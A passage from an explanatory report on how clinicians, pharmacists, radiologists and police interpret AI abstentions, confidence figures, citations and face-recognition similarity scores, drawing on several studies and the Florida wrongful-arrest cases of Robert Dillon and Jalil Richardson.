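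The scores that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think of heart failure first and not consider pneumonia. This could have happened in most cases, because at least 18 of the 23 patients had only one prediction withheld. To test this, researchers could hide all three scores whenever the model abstains on one. If the rate of missed treatments then fell back to about 31%, the visible scores would be the likely cause. If the rate stayed high, it would be more plausible that clinicians had misunderstood the message.

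Clinicians also found the cases harder when the model abstained. On a four-point scale, they rated difficulty at an average of 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with some withheld. A doctor who believes the software could not assess a case might hesitate to start treatment. But the change is small, and nobody has shown that the clinicians who gave higher ratings were the ones who missed treatments.

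### What the survey leaves uncertain

The cases without AI always came first, which matters most for the main result. The rate of missed treatments was 31% in the first three cases and 41–42% in later ones, whether clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions or none. If clinicians became tired or careless during the survey, the rate could have risen in both groups without any effect from the AI. Missed treatments for the other conditions fell slightly in the later cases, which makes this explanation less likely, but accurate predictions could have hidden the effect of fatigue. A third group that completed all nine cases without AI would have shown whether the rate rose regardless of the AI.

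The comparison between the two groups with AI does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups and both groups saw those cases in the same part of the survey. This comparison supports the finding that abstention reduces needless treatments, but it cannot show whether abstention is worse than having no AI.

Clinicians typically finished the survey in about 20 minutes, and no patient depended on their answers. In a hospital they might be more careful, or busier and more easily influenced. The survey also asked for diagnoses and treatments but not which tests clinicians would order next, so it doesn't show whether they would gather more information when the AI abstains, which may be the best response.

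Abstention probably looked better in this study than it would in practice, because the predictions to hide were chosen by hand and the choice was nearly ideal. An ordinary algorithm would hide more correct predictions, which had helped clinicians, and show more wrong ones, which had harmed them. Even with selection by hand, the 9% error rate among the 107 visible predictions implies that about ten were wrong.

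### Abstention on wildlife photographs

An abstention can also improve people's decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred to a person on all 80 photographs, and the researchers selected them so that its own predictions were right exactly half the time. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. Accuracy figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

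| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Participant told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not know its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, although the study did not record how long they took. In the hospital survey, abstention also made cases seem harder, but without the same benefit.

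Although half of the AI's predictions were right, seeing them lowered participants' accuracy overall. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. People and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Where the AI was right, most participants already agreed with it and had little to gain, but where it was wrong, many were unsure and easily misled.

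Differences between the tasks could explain why abstention had different effects. The wildlife task asked a single yes-or-no question, so hiding the prediction left nothing else from the AI on the screen, whereas the clinicians still saw scores for other diseases. The wildlife study also measured overall accuracy, which would not show whether participants missed more animals while reporting fewer that were not there. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

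### Simulated clinicians

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention from stored records. If a system answers a share *c* of cases (its coverage), the calculation is:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = c \cdot a_{\text{AI}} + (1-c) \cdot a_{\text{person}}$$

Here *a*<sub>AI</sub> is the system's accuracy on the cases it answers, and *a*<sub>person</sub> is people's accuracy on the rest. Because *a*<sub>person</sub> usually comes from decisions made without the AI, the calculation assumes that people decide no differently when they know the AI has abstained. The simulations of decision referral in breast screening rely on this assumption for mammograms that the AI did not label.

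*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital to simulate emergency departments. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A separate program, the auditor, hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

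The simulated clinicians started from the decisions in the records and changed them only if the AI rated the patient as sicker than they had. They always accepted such a warning for patients who were elderly, took many medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For everyone else, they accepted it 20% of the time. If the auditor hid the prediction, the recorded decision stood. The table gives the AUROC, which here measures how well the decisions separated patients with a bad outcome from the rest. It shows the best of three auditors for each task.

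| Task | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped most at discharge, where the AI was less accurate than the clinicians and its warnings made their decisions much worse. At triage, where the AI was more accurate, showing every prediction worked better. Compared with clinicians alone, the best auditor improved the AUROC by at most 0.012, and in Boston it made discharge decisions slightly worse.

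Gains this small could disappear if real clinicians reacted to a hidden prediction. The simulation could not show such a reaction because its rules excluded the error that increased in the hospital survey: a simulated clinician could never miss a sick patient whom the real one had recognized, even when the auditor hid the prediction. Among 1,000 patients who needed treatment for a condition the model had skipped, a hospital would expect 310 missed treatments if it used the survey's rate without AI, but 420 if it used the rate under abstention. For the wildlife photographs, assuming that people decide as they would without AI would have made abstention look less useful than it was.

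Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert. They warn that clinicians might start to ignore predictions that appear only some of the time. Or clinicians might learn that the auditor removes bad predictions and trust the remaining ones too much, which would be dangerous if the auditor became less accurate as the patient population changed. Clinicians can also fail to notice a hidden alert, as apparently happened with COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label.

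The paper proposes a trial with three groups of clinicians. One group would receive the AI's recommendations for all patients, another would receive them with some withheld, and the third would receive none. The trial would need to count missed and unnecessary treatments separately, because one kind of error can replace the other while overall accuracy stays nearly the same.

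## What clinicians do when the AI shows its confidence

An AI system can hide its doubtful predictions, or it can show every prediction with a confidence figure and let the clinician decide which ones to ignore. In experiments, such figures changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. Pharmacists who saw an AI's confidence caught more wrong pills but also rejected more right ones. When an AI's probabilities were uncertain, radiologists made worse diagnoses with them than without them.

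### Pharmacists checking pills

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the vial contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 American pharmacists do this on a screen by comparing a photograph of a filled vial with a reference picture, then accepting or rejecting the vial. Each pharmacist made 100 checks with an AI's help and 100 without.

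Fifteen of the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only the AI's checkmarks for whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other 15 saw the same checkmarks and a histogram of the AI's confidence. To produce the histogram, the image network made 50 predictions for each photograph, each time with random parts of the network switched off. The histogram shows high confidence when the 50 probabilities cluster near 100% and low confidence when they scatter.

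The network was over 98% accurate, but the researchers chose images on which it identified only 79% of the pills correctly, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision. Without AI, they had only one rate for wrong pills and one for right pills, so each of these rates appears twice in the table.

| Pill and AI's advice | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | Checkmarks only | Checkmarks and histogram |
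|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected patients when the AI advised pharmacists to accept a wrong pill. That conclusion rests on two checks per pharmacist, or 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists got 25 right with the histogram and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

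The larger categories are more informative. When the AI correctly advised accepting a pill, pharmacists rejected it 5.9% of the time with the histogram, compared with 0.8% with the checkmarks alone. Per 100 checks, pharmacists with the histogram let through about one fewer wrong pill and rejected about two more right ones than with the checkmarks alone. The researchers consider this worthwhile because a needless second check does far less harm than the wrong drug.

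The tradeoff would be less favorable in a real pharmacy, where far fewer vials hold the wrong pill. Almost a quarter did in the experiment, but the paper cites a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, 150 of 10,000 vials would hold the wrong pill. If the AI's advice were always right and pharmacists reacted as they did in the experiment, the histogram would help them catch about six more of those errors, but they would also reject about 500 more vials that held the right pill.

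Pharmacists with the histogram were also faster than those with checkmarks alone in all four situations, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per check. They were faster than pharmacists without AI except when the AI wrongly advised rejecting a pill. But the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and only one of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the checkmark group. With 15 people in each group, these differences in age and experience could account for some of the difference in speed.

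### Radiologists and AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated as an NBER working paper in 2023) tested whether radiologists correctly combine an AI's probability with what they see themselves. The 227 participants read chest X-rays from past patients and gave the probability of each disease. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history, which the AI did not have, consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

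The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, they moved their own toward the AI's, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved when the radiologist was unsure and got worse when the radiologist was confident.

The clinical history did improve diagnoses, so these radiologists gained more from information that wasn't in the image than from the AI's probability, which was based on the same image.

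### Measuring departures from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability after new evidence. A person who followed it with correct beliefs about the AI would never do worse on average after seeing the AI's output, because they could always ignore it. Some diagnoses got worse, which shows that the radiologists were combining the evidence incorrectly.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same patient's X-ray with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the first reading. The reading without AI gave the radiologist's probability of disease from the X-ray alone. From these readings, the team estimated how often the disease was present for each combination of the radiologist's probability and the AI's. They used this estimate as the probability the radiologist should have given with AI, and compared it with the one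 the radiologist actually gave.

A simplified version of their model uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L^{w}$$

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often the AI gives this output for patients with the disease than for patients without it. The exponent *w* is the weight the radiologist puts on the AI, and its correct value is 1.

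Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and a calibrated AI gives one of them a probability of 50%. The AI has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1, so *L* is 9. For a disease this uncommon, a probability of 50% is strong evidence, even though it looks noncommittal. The radiologist, looking at the X-ray alone, puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1/4.

| Calculation | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
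| Radiologist alone | 0.25 | 20% |
| AI at full weight, *L* = 9, *w* = 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| AI at half weight, *L* = 9, *w* = ½ | 0.75 | 43% |
| AI at full weight, *L* = 2, *w* = 1 | 0.50 | 33% |

If the AI and the radiologist rely on independent evidence, the correct probability of pneumonia is 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight arrives at 43% and may fail to report a pneumonia that is more likely than not. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They prove that AI help cannot be harmful if automation neglect is the radiologist's only mistake. In the example, 43% is still closer to 69% than the radiologist's original 20%.

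The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If the AI's output depends mostly on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds much less information. Among patients who look the same to the radiologist, that output might be only twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without, which makes *L* equal to 2 and the right answer 33%. A radiologist who still assumes a ratio of 9 and gives it half weight overshoots to 43%. If the radiologist reports pneumonia at any probability above 40%, using the AI's output has changed a correct decision into a false alarm.

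This combination of mistakes fit the data best, and it helps explain why an uncertain AI did harm. When the AI is highly confident, its evidence may be strong enough to lead to the right decision even if the radiologist combines it badly with what they already know. When the AI is uncertain, it adds little to that knowledge, so a mistake in combining the two can easily do more harm than the new evidence does good.

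The team then calculated who should diagnose each case. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists had correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own, so better training might change this result. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the reference diagnoses are expert opinion, and "worse" here means further from what five specialists thought.

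### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

If people use a probability badly, another way of describing the AI's reliability might serve them better. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several descriptions on 272 members of the American public. Participants read a short profile of a person and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice judgments, they made 40 more, and the AI was right on 80% of those.

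One group of participants had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was 80% accurate overall, its confidence in that case, or its accuracy on similar people. To estimate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model to sort people into groups by how often the first model was right about them. A participant might read that the AI was right for 82.5% of people like the one in the case.

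The researchers chose the cases so that about half of the AI's errors came with high and half with low confidence. In the table, the share of correct judgments comes from the study. The last three columns are rough estimates from its statistical model, for a participant of typical age and practice score.

| What participants saw | Correct judgments | Followed right advice | Followed confident wrong advice | Followed doubtful wrong advice |
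|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

Participants who were told only that the AI was 80% accurate did not do significantly better than those without AI. This figure was the same for every case, so it could not help them decide which answers to doubt. Participants who saw either of the case-by-case figures did significantly better than those without AI. These figures made people more willing to reject the AI's errors when its confidence was low, but also more likely to accept them when it was high. The two effects almost canceled out, so most of the improvement came from people following correct advice more often.

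*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, uses this experiment to recommend that clinical systems show doctors the AI's accuracy on similar past patients. Its abstract describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that claim well. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed confident errors more often than people who saw only its answer, and slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, though the latter difference was not significant.

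The main advantage of showing accuracy on similar cases may be that it can reveal overconfidence, for example when a model states 95% confidence for a type of patient it has usually misdiagnosed. The experiment also could not test this, because Behzad and colleagues selected only cases in which the stated confidence and the accuracy on similar cases were both above 80% or both below it. Doctors may react differently from the participants, who were members of the public without the expertise to judge the AI's advice.

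### Confidence in words

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) expressed the AI's confidence in words instead of percentages. They cite one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium, so readers may well disagree about such a number too. Their 184 participants, also members of the public, answered 20 logic puzzles. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, with a label indicating high, moderate or slight confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

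In eight puzzles, the AI showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer. In seven puzzles, the confidence label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Participants followed wrong answers labelled as high confidence and rejected right answers labelled as low confidence.

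Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they varied something closer to error detection. Clear wording makes readers respond to the label, so it helps only to the extent that the label is accurate.

### Showing which facts cause the doubt

A doctor cannot tell from a confidence figure what to check. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) developed egRUE, a method that divides a model's uncertainty among the facts about the patient. The model compresses those facts into a short summary and uses it to make a prediction. A second network tries to reconstruct the original facts from the same summary. Its reconstructions are accurate for patients like those in the training data and poor for unusual ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

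The method then weights the error for each fact by that fact's importance to the prediction:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \sum_{j} \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here *x* is the original value of fact *j*, *x̂* is its reconstructed value, and ω is its share of the importance. The shares add up to 1. For example, a patient smokes (recorded as 1), and the network reconstructs this as 0.2. If smoking has 60% of the importance, it contributes (1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48.

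The paper describes a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no for smoking was not enough and that one needed to know how much the man smoked. The record lacked this information, and the oncologist identified the gap. The method had only pointed to a fact already in the record, much as INTERNIST-1's list of unexplained findings did. A large contribution from smoking means that the value is hard to reconstruct and matters to the prediction. It does not show that more detail about smoking would change the result.

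On four medical datasets, egRUE's scores separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.93, at least as high as any rival method in the developers' own tests. There is much less evidence on how doctors use the explanations. Five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each shown with the model's classification and an uncertainty score. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

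The experts then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the classification had changed. Their confidence tended to rise when the classification was right and fall when it was wrong with high uncertainty. When the classification was wrong with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the experts became more confident in the wrong answer. In all four, they explained that the highlighted areas matched their own reasons for doubt. The explanation of the uncertainty had apparently persuaded them that the model understood the image, so they trusted its answer more.

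Wang, Duell and colleagues conclude that the explanations increase trust where it is deserved and reduce it where it is not. The study had only 45 responses and no comparison group, so the evidence for this is only suggestive. It also did not measure whether the experts would order a test or look for more information, and prompting them to do so is the main reason to explain where the doubt comes from.

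### Citations as a sign of confidence

Many medical chatbots cite sources for their answers, and readers can take a citation as a reason for confidence even though it doesn't state a probability. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

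Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which CORA's advice could have improved or worsened the outcome.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

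The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support for it, compared with 66% when they did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. When such a passage accompanied a wrong answer, it could make a physician abandon a correct answer.

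The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own choice may have been more likely both to rate the passages as supportive and to switch. The drop from 92% to 35% may therefore overstate the effect of the citations. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

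CORA has a more direct signal of missing information, but the physicians never saw it. After each search, the system judges whether it has found enough evidence, and if not, it records what is missing and searches again. It judged the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of the questions in the full collection, and Chanda and colleagues drew the physicians' questions from those. Nobody has tested whether the physicians would have been more careful if a note had told them that the search had failed to find the necessary evidence.

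### Learning from outcomes

People might learn to read confidence figures correctly by seeing how often they turn out to be right. Participants in the income experiment were told after every judgment whether they had been correct. Gurney and colleagues take the results as a sign that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. But every group received this feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed. Even with feedback, participants who saw high confidence still followed most of the confident errors.

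Clinicians also can't judge from a single outcome whether a system's stated confidence is accurate. A calibrated system that states 80% confidence should be wrong in one case out of five, so one error does not show that the figure is too high. Ten cases are not enough either, because a system that is right only 60% of the time will still get at least eight out of ten right about one time in six. A doctor may need to see dozens of cases at the same level of confidence to notice the difference, and often never learns the true diagnosis.

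Practice without reliable feedback is even less likely to help. The radiologists in the X-ray study became faster as they got used to the software, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order in which they read the cases affected the quality of their diagnoses. A hospital could instead compare the system's stated confidence with confirmed diagnoses across all its patients and correct the figures before doctors see them. That would fix miscalibration, but it would not stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice.

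## Face recognition scores read as probabilities: the Florida arrests

Most of the diagnostic systems above state a probability, even if it is a poor one. Face recognition software instead scores how alike two images are, and a similarity score shown as a percentage is easy to mistake for a probability. In August 2024, a deputy in Fort Myers, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon on a charge of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant more than 300 miles away. The warrant application cited "a 93% match on facial features". Dillon had never been to the town where the restaurant is, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

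Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, represents him. The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July. It quotes police notes and the warrant application, but it presents one side of a pending lawsuit. It makes several claims only "upon information and belief", meaning that Dillon believes them but cannot yet prove them.

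### From a photograph to a ranked list

An officer starts a search with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It then calculates a similarity score between this template and the template of every image in a database, and returns the highest-scoring images as a ranked list. Depending on the settings, the list may contain dozens or hundreds of faces. If the person in the probe image is among them, they may not be near the top.

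Suppose a template had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) for the probe image and (0.8, 0.6) for a stored one. Their cosine similarity, the measure COMPOSER used to compare patients, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. One developer might display this as 96%. Another might display 98%, using a scale on which opposite templates score 0 and identical ones 100. A third might use a scale from 0 to 1,000. The faces are equally similar in all three cases, and none of the scores is the probability that they belong to the same person.

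Developers also design and train their algorithms differently, so 93% from one system may mean something else in another.

### How the score reached a judge

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. According to the ACLU, these pictures showed the man's face blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator searched booking photographs and the local sex offender registry without success, then sent pictures of the man to neighboring police forces.

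A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied in December. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant had run the photographs through "a facial recognition program" and found the 93% match to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that he did not warn the investigator that the result was only a lead, or mention the picture's poor quality, the number of other candidates or their scores.

The investigator then collected evidence for and against Dillon. By the ACLU's account, he gave the judge only the evidence against him:

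| Evidence | Suggests Dillon was the man | In the warrant application |
|---|---|---|
| 93% match | Yes | Yes |
| The restaurant's manager picked his photograph from six | Yes | Yes |
| The manager knew the man as a regular customer | No | No |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | No | No |
| License plate readers in the county had not recorded his vehicles around that date | No | No |
| Dillon denied it by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | No | No |

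The license plate search is weak evidence, because a man can travel in someone else's car or on a road without a plate reader. The manager's remark that the man was a regular customer is much stronger evidence. She was busy that night and did not follow his conversation with the girl, so her identification depended on having seen him in the restaurant before. If he was a regular, he was very unlikely to live at the other end of the state. She still wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of her choice.

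The real culprit had apparently ordered his food online, so the restaurant may have had his phone number or payment details. Footage from his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. The ACLU alleges that the police asked for neither the details nor the footage, either of which might have identified him.

A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024, and the deputy arrested Dillon on August 26. Prosecutors dropped the charge 59 days later. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that his lawyer had provided evidence that he was at work on the day in question.

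The Jacksonville Beach police have replied only that the state attorney's office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, has publicly rejected the idea that a face recognition hit is probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. He said he would probably throw anyone who brought him such a case out of his office.

### Which system produced the 93%

Early reports, including WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), attributed the score to FACES, a face database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida. This matched the original lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which stated that the sergeant had submitted the pictures to FACES.

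In the July version, the lawyers write only that he submitted them to "an FRT database" (FRT is facial recognition technology). They describe FACES as one of the systems available to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office and no longer sue the Pinellas sheriff. Neither the amended complaint nor the investigator's notes identify which system produced the score. Without the name, a reader could not look up what 93% meant on that system's scale.

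While still a defendant, the Pinellas office told WUSF that "facial recognition results are never matches" and that officers must establish probable cause independently. It called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false".

### Why 93% is not a 93% chance

FACES shows the scale of such a search, even if Dillon's score came from another system. In 2022 it held over 38.5 million images, including booking photographs and driver's license pictures. Suppose the software returns every image above a certain score, and that one in a million comparisons between different people exceeds it. This false-match rate is an assumption, not a measurement of FACES. The expected number of wrong images is:

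$$38{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 38.5$$

So about 38 images of the wrong people would pass the threshold. At best, one more image shows the culprit. More generally, let *N* be the number of images, *f* the false-match rate, and *c* the chance that the culprit has one image in the database and that it passes. Over many searches, the share of returned images that show the culprit is:

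$$\frac{c}{c + N f}$$

The table gives this share for three false-match rates:

| False-match rate | Wrong images expected | Culprit always found (*c* = 1) | Culprit found half the time (*c* = 0.5) | Culprit not in the database (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 21% | 11% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 72% | 56% | 0% |

If an employer used the same software to search 1,000 staff photographs, 99.8% of the returned images would be of the right person, assuming a false-match rate of one in a million and *c* at 0.5. A score that is almost conclusive in a small database can therefore be very weak evidence in a large one.

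These calculations treat every returned image as equally likely to be the culprit's, which underrates a good system. With a clear picture, the culprit's image will usually score higher than a stranger's, so the first candidate is more likely to be right than the twentieth. But if the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and one of them still comes first. In a larger database, that first candidate is likely to look more like the culprit, because the software has more faces to choose from. A search of millions of images can therefore easily give an innocent person a high score.

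The other candidates' scores would help an investigator interpret the first one. If the best candidate scores 93% and the next four score between 91% and 92%, the software has found several people who look about equally like the culprit. If the next best scores 60%, the first candidate stands out. The ACLU alleges that the investigator in Dillon's case received only one name and one score. If so, he could not have told whether other candidates had scored nearly as high.

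A similarity score also does not by itself show that a photograph is poor. The ACLU cites guidance from a federal forensic standards body that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centers of the eyes, and that 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. With a blurred picture, the software may compare little more than the outline of a face but still return a score on the same scale. Google's retinal software, by contrast, alerted nurses in Thailand when a photograph was too poor to grade.

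The false-match rate can also depend on a person's race. In 2019 tests by NIST, the US standards agency, error rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software. If the rate were ten times higher for everyone in the database in the example above, the search would return about 385 wrong images at the same threshold. Dillon is white, and the lower error rate for white faces did not protect him. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejects the assumption that its technology discriminates by skin tone.

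News outlets have also taken the score for a probability. Reason wrote that the software had identified Dillon "with 93 percent confidence". Biometric Update's *Daytona Beach approves police facial recognition searches of driver's license photos* calls the figure a "match probability score". The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office itself told the television station Action News Jax that a similarity score is "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". But the software has already calculated how similar the patterns are, and the relevant uncertainty is whether they come from the same person.

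### A low score and an 85% match

In an earlier Jacksonville case, an analyst apparently ignored a useful warning. In 2015, detectives used FACES to search for a match to a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine (the ACLU says he bought it). The search led them to Willie Allen Lynch. The ACLU alleges that the software indicated low confidence, but that an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Detectives conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs.

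Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not obtain enough evidence before his trial to challenge the system. His case therefore leaves open whether the low score correctly indicated a false match, but it shows that officers who receive a match through an analyst may never learn that its score was low.

Jalil Richardson's case is closer to Dillon's. In April 2025, a man told Jacksonville police that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket parking lot. The police ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which suggested Richardson, who lived almost 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife told Action News Jax that an officer had given an 85% match as the reason for the charge (*Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*). Richardson spent 33 days in jail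 in North Carolina and 50 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his timecards showed that he had been at work.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that face recognition decided the case. It told Action News Jax that the software only suggested a suspect. The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about 30 minutes with the seller, then separately picked Richardson from photo lineups. The ACLU mentions only the buyer's identification. Prosecutors told the station that the 85% match and two eyewitnesses were enough for probable cause.

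### Why a lineup repeats the error

The prosecutors' reasoning would be sound if the match and the identifications were independent. In a photo lineup, the police put the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent and the police found him for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as owning the same kind of car as the culprit, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who picks the suspect from such a lineup therefore provides new evidence.

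Face recognition selects a suspect because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose lineup fillers who resemble the suspect, and these fillers usually look less like the culprit than he does. If the suspect is innocent, even an honest witness with a good memory may pick him because his face is the closest match. The ACLU describes such an identification as the same error occurring twice.

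Made-up figures show how much evidence this costs. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit's photograph 80% of the time when he is in the lineup. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if he is there for an unrelated reason, but 60% of the time if the software chose him for his looks. Being picked is then eight times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an ordinary innocent one, but only 1.33 times as likely as for an innocent lookalike. These ratios change the chance of guilt as follows:

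| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a witness picks an ordinary suspect | After a witness picks a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 57% |

The 2.5% in the first row is the chance that a candidate in the first row of the database table is the right person. An eyewitness picking him from a lineup barely changes that chance, though a judge who reads about a match and an eyewitness may think the case is strong. The radiologists in the last section made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

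A second witness may not solve the problem, because the same resemblance can mislead both. Richardson's two witnesses had half an hour to study the seller's face, far better conditions than a glimpse in a restaurant, and both still chose the wrong man. Phone location records, receipts and timecards are better checks because they do not depend on what a suspect looks like.

According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 known US cases of wrongful arrest after a false match. The count includes only cases that became public. It cannot show how often a lineup after a match goes wrong, because it leaves out the number of searches and correct arrests.

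### When the match is correct

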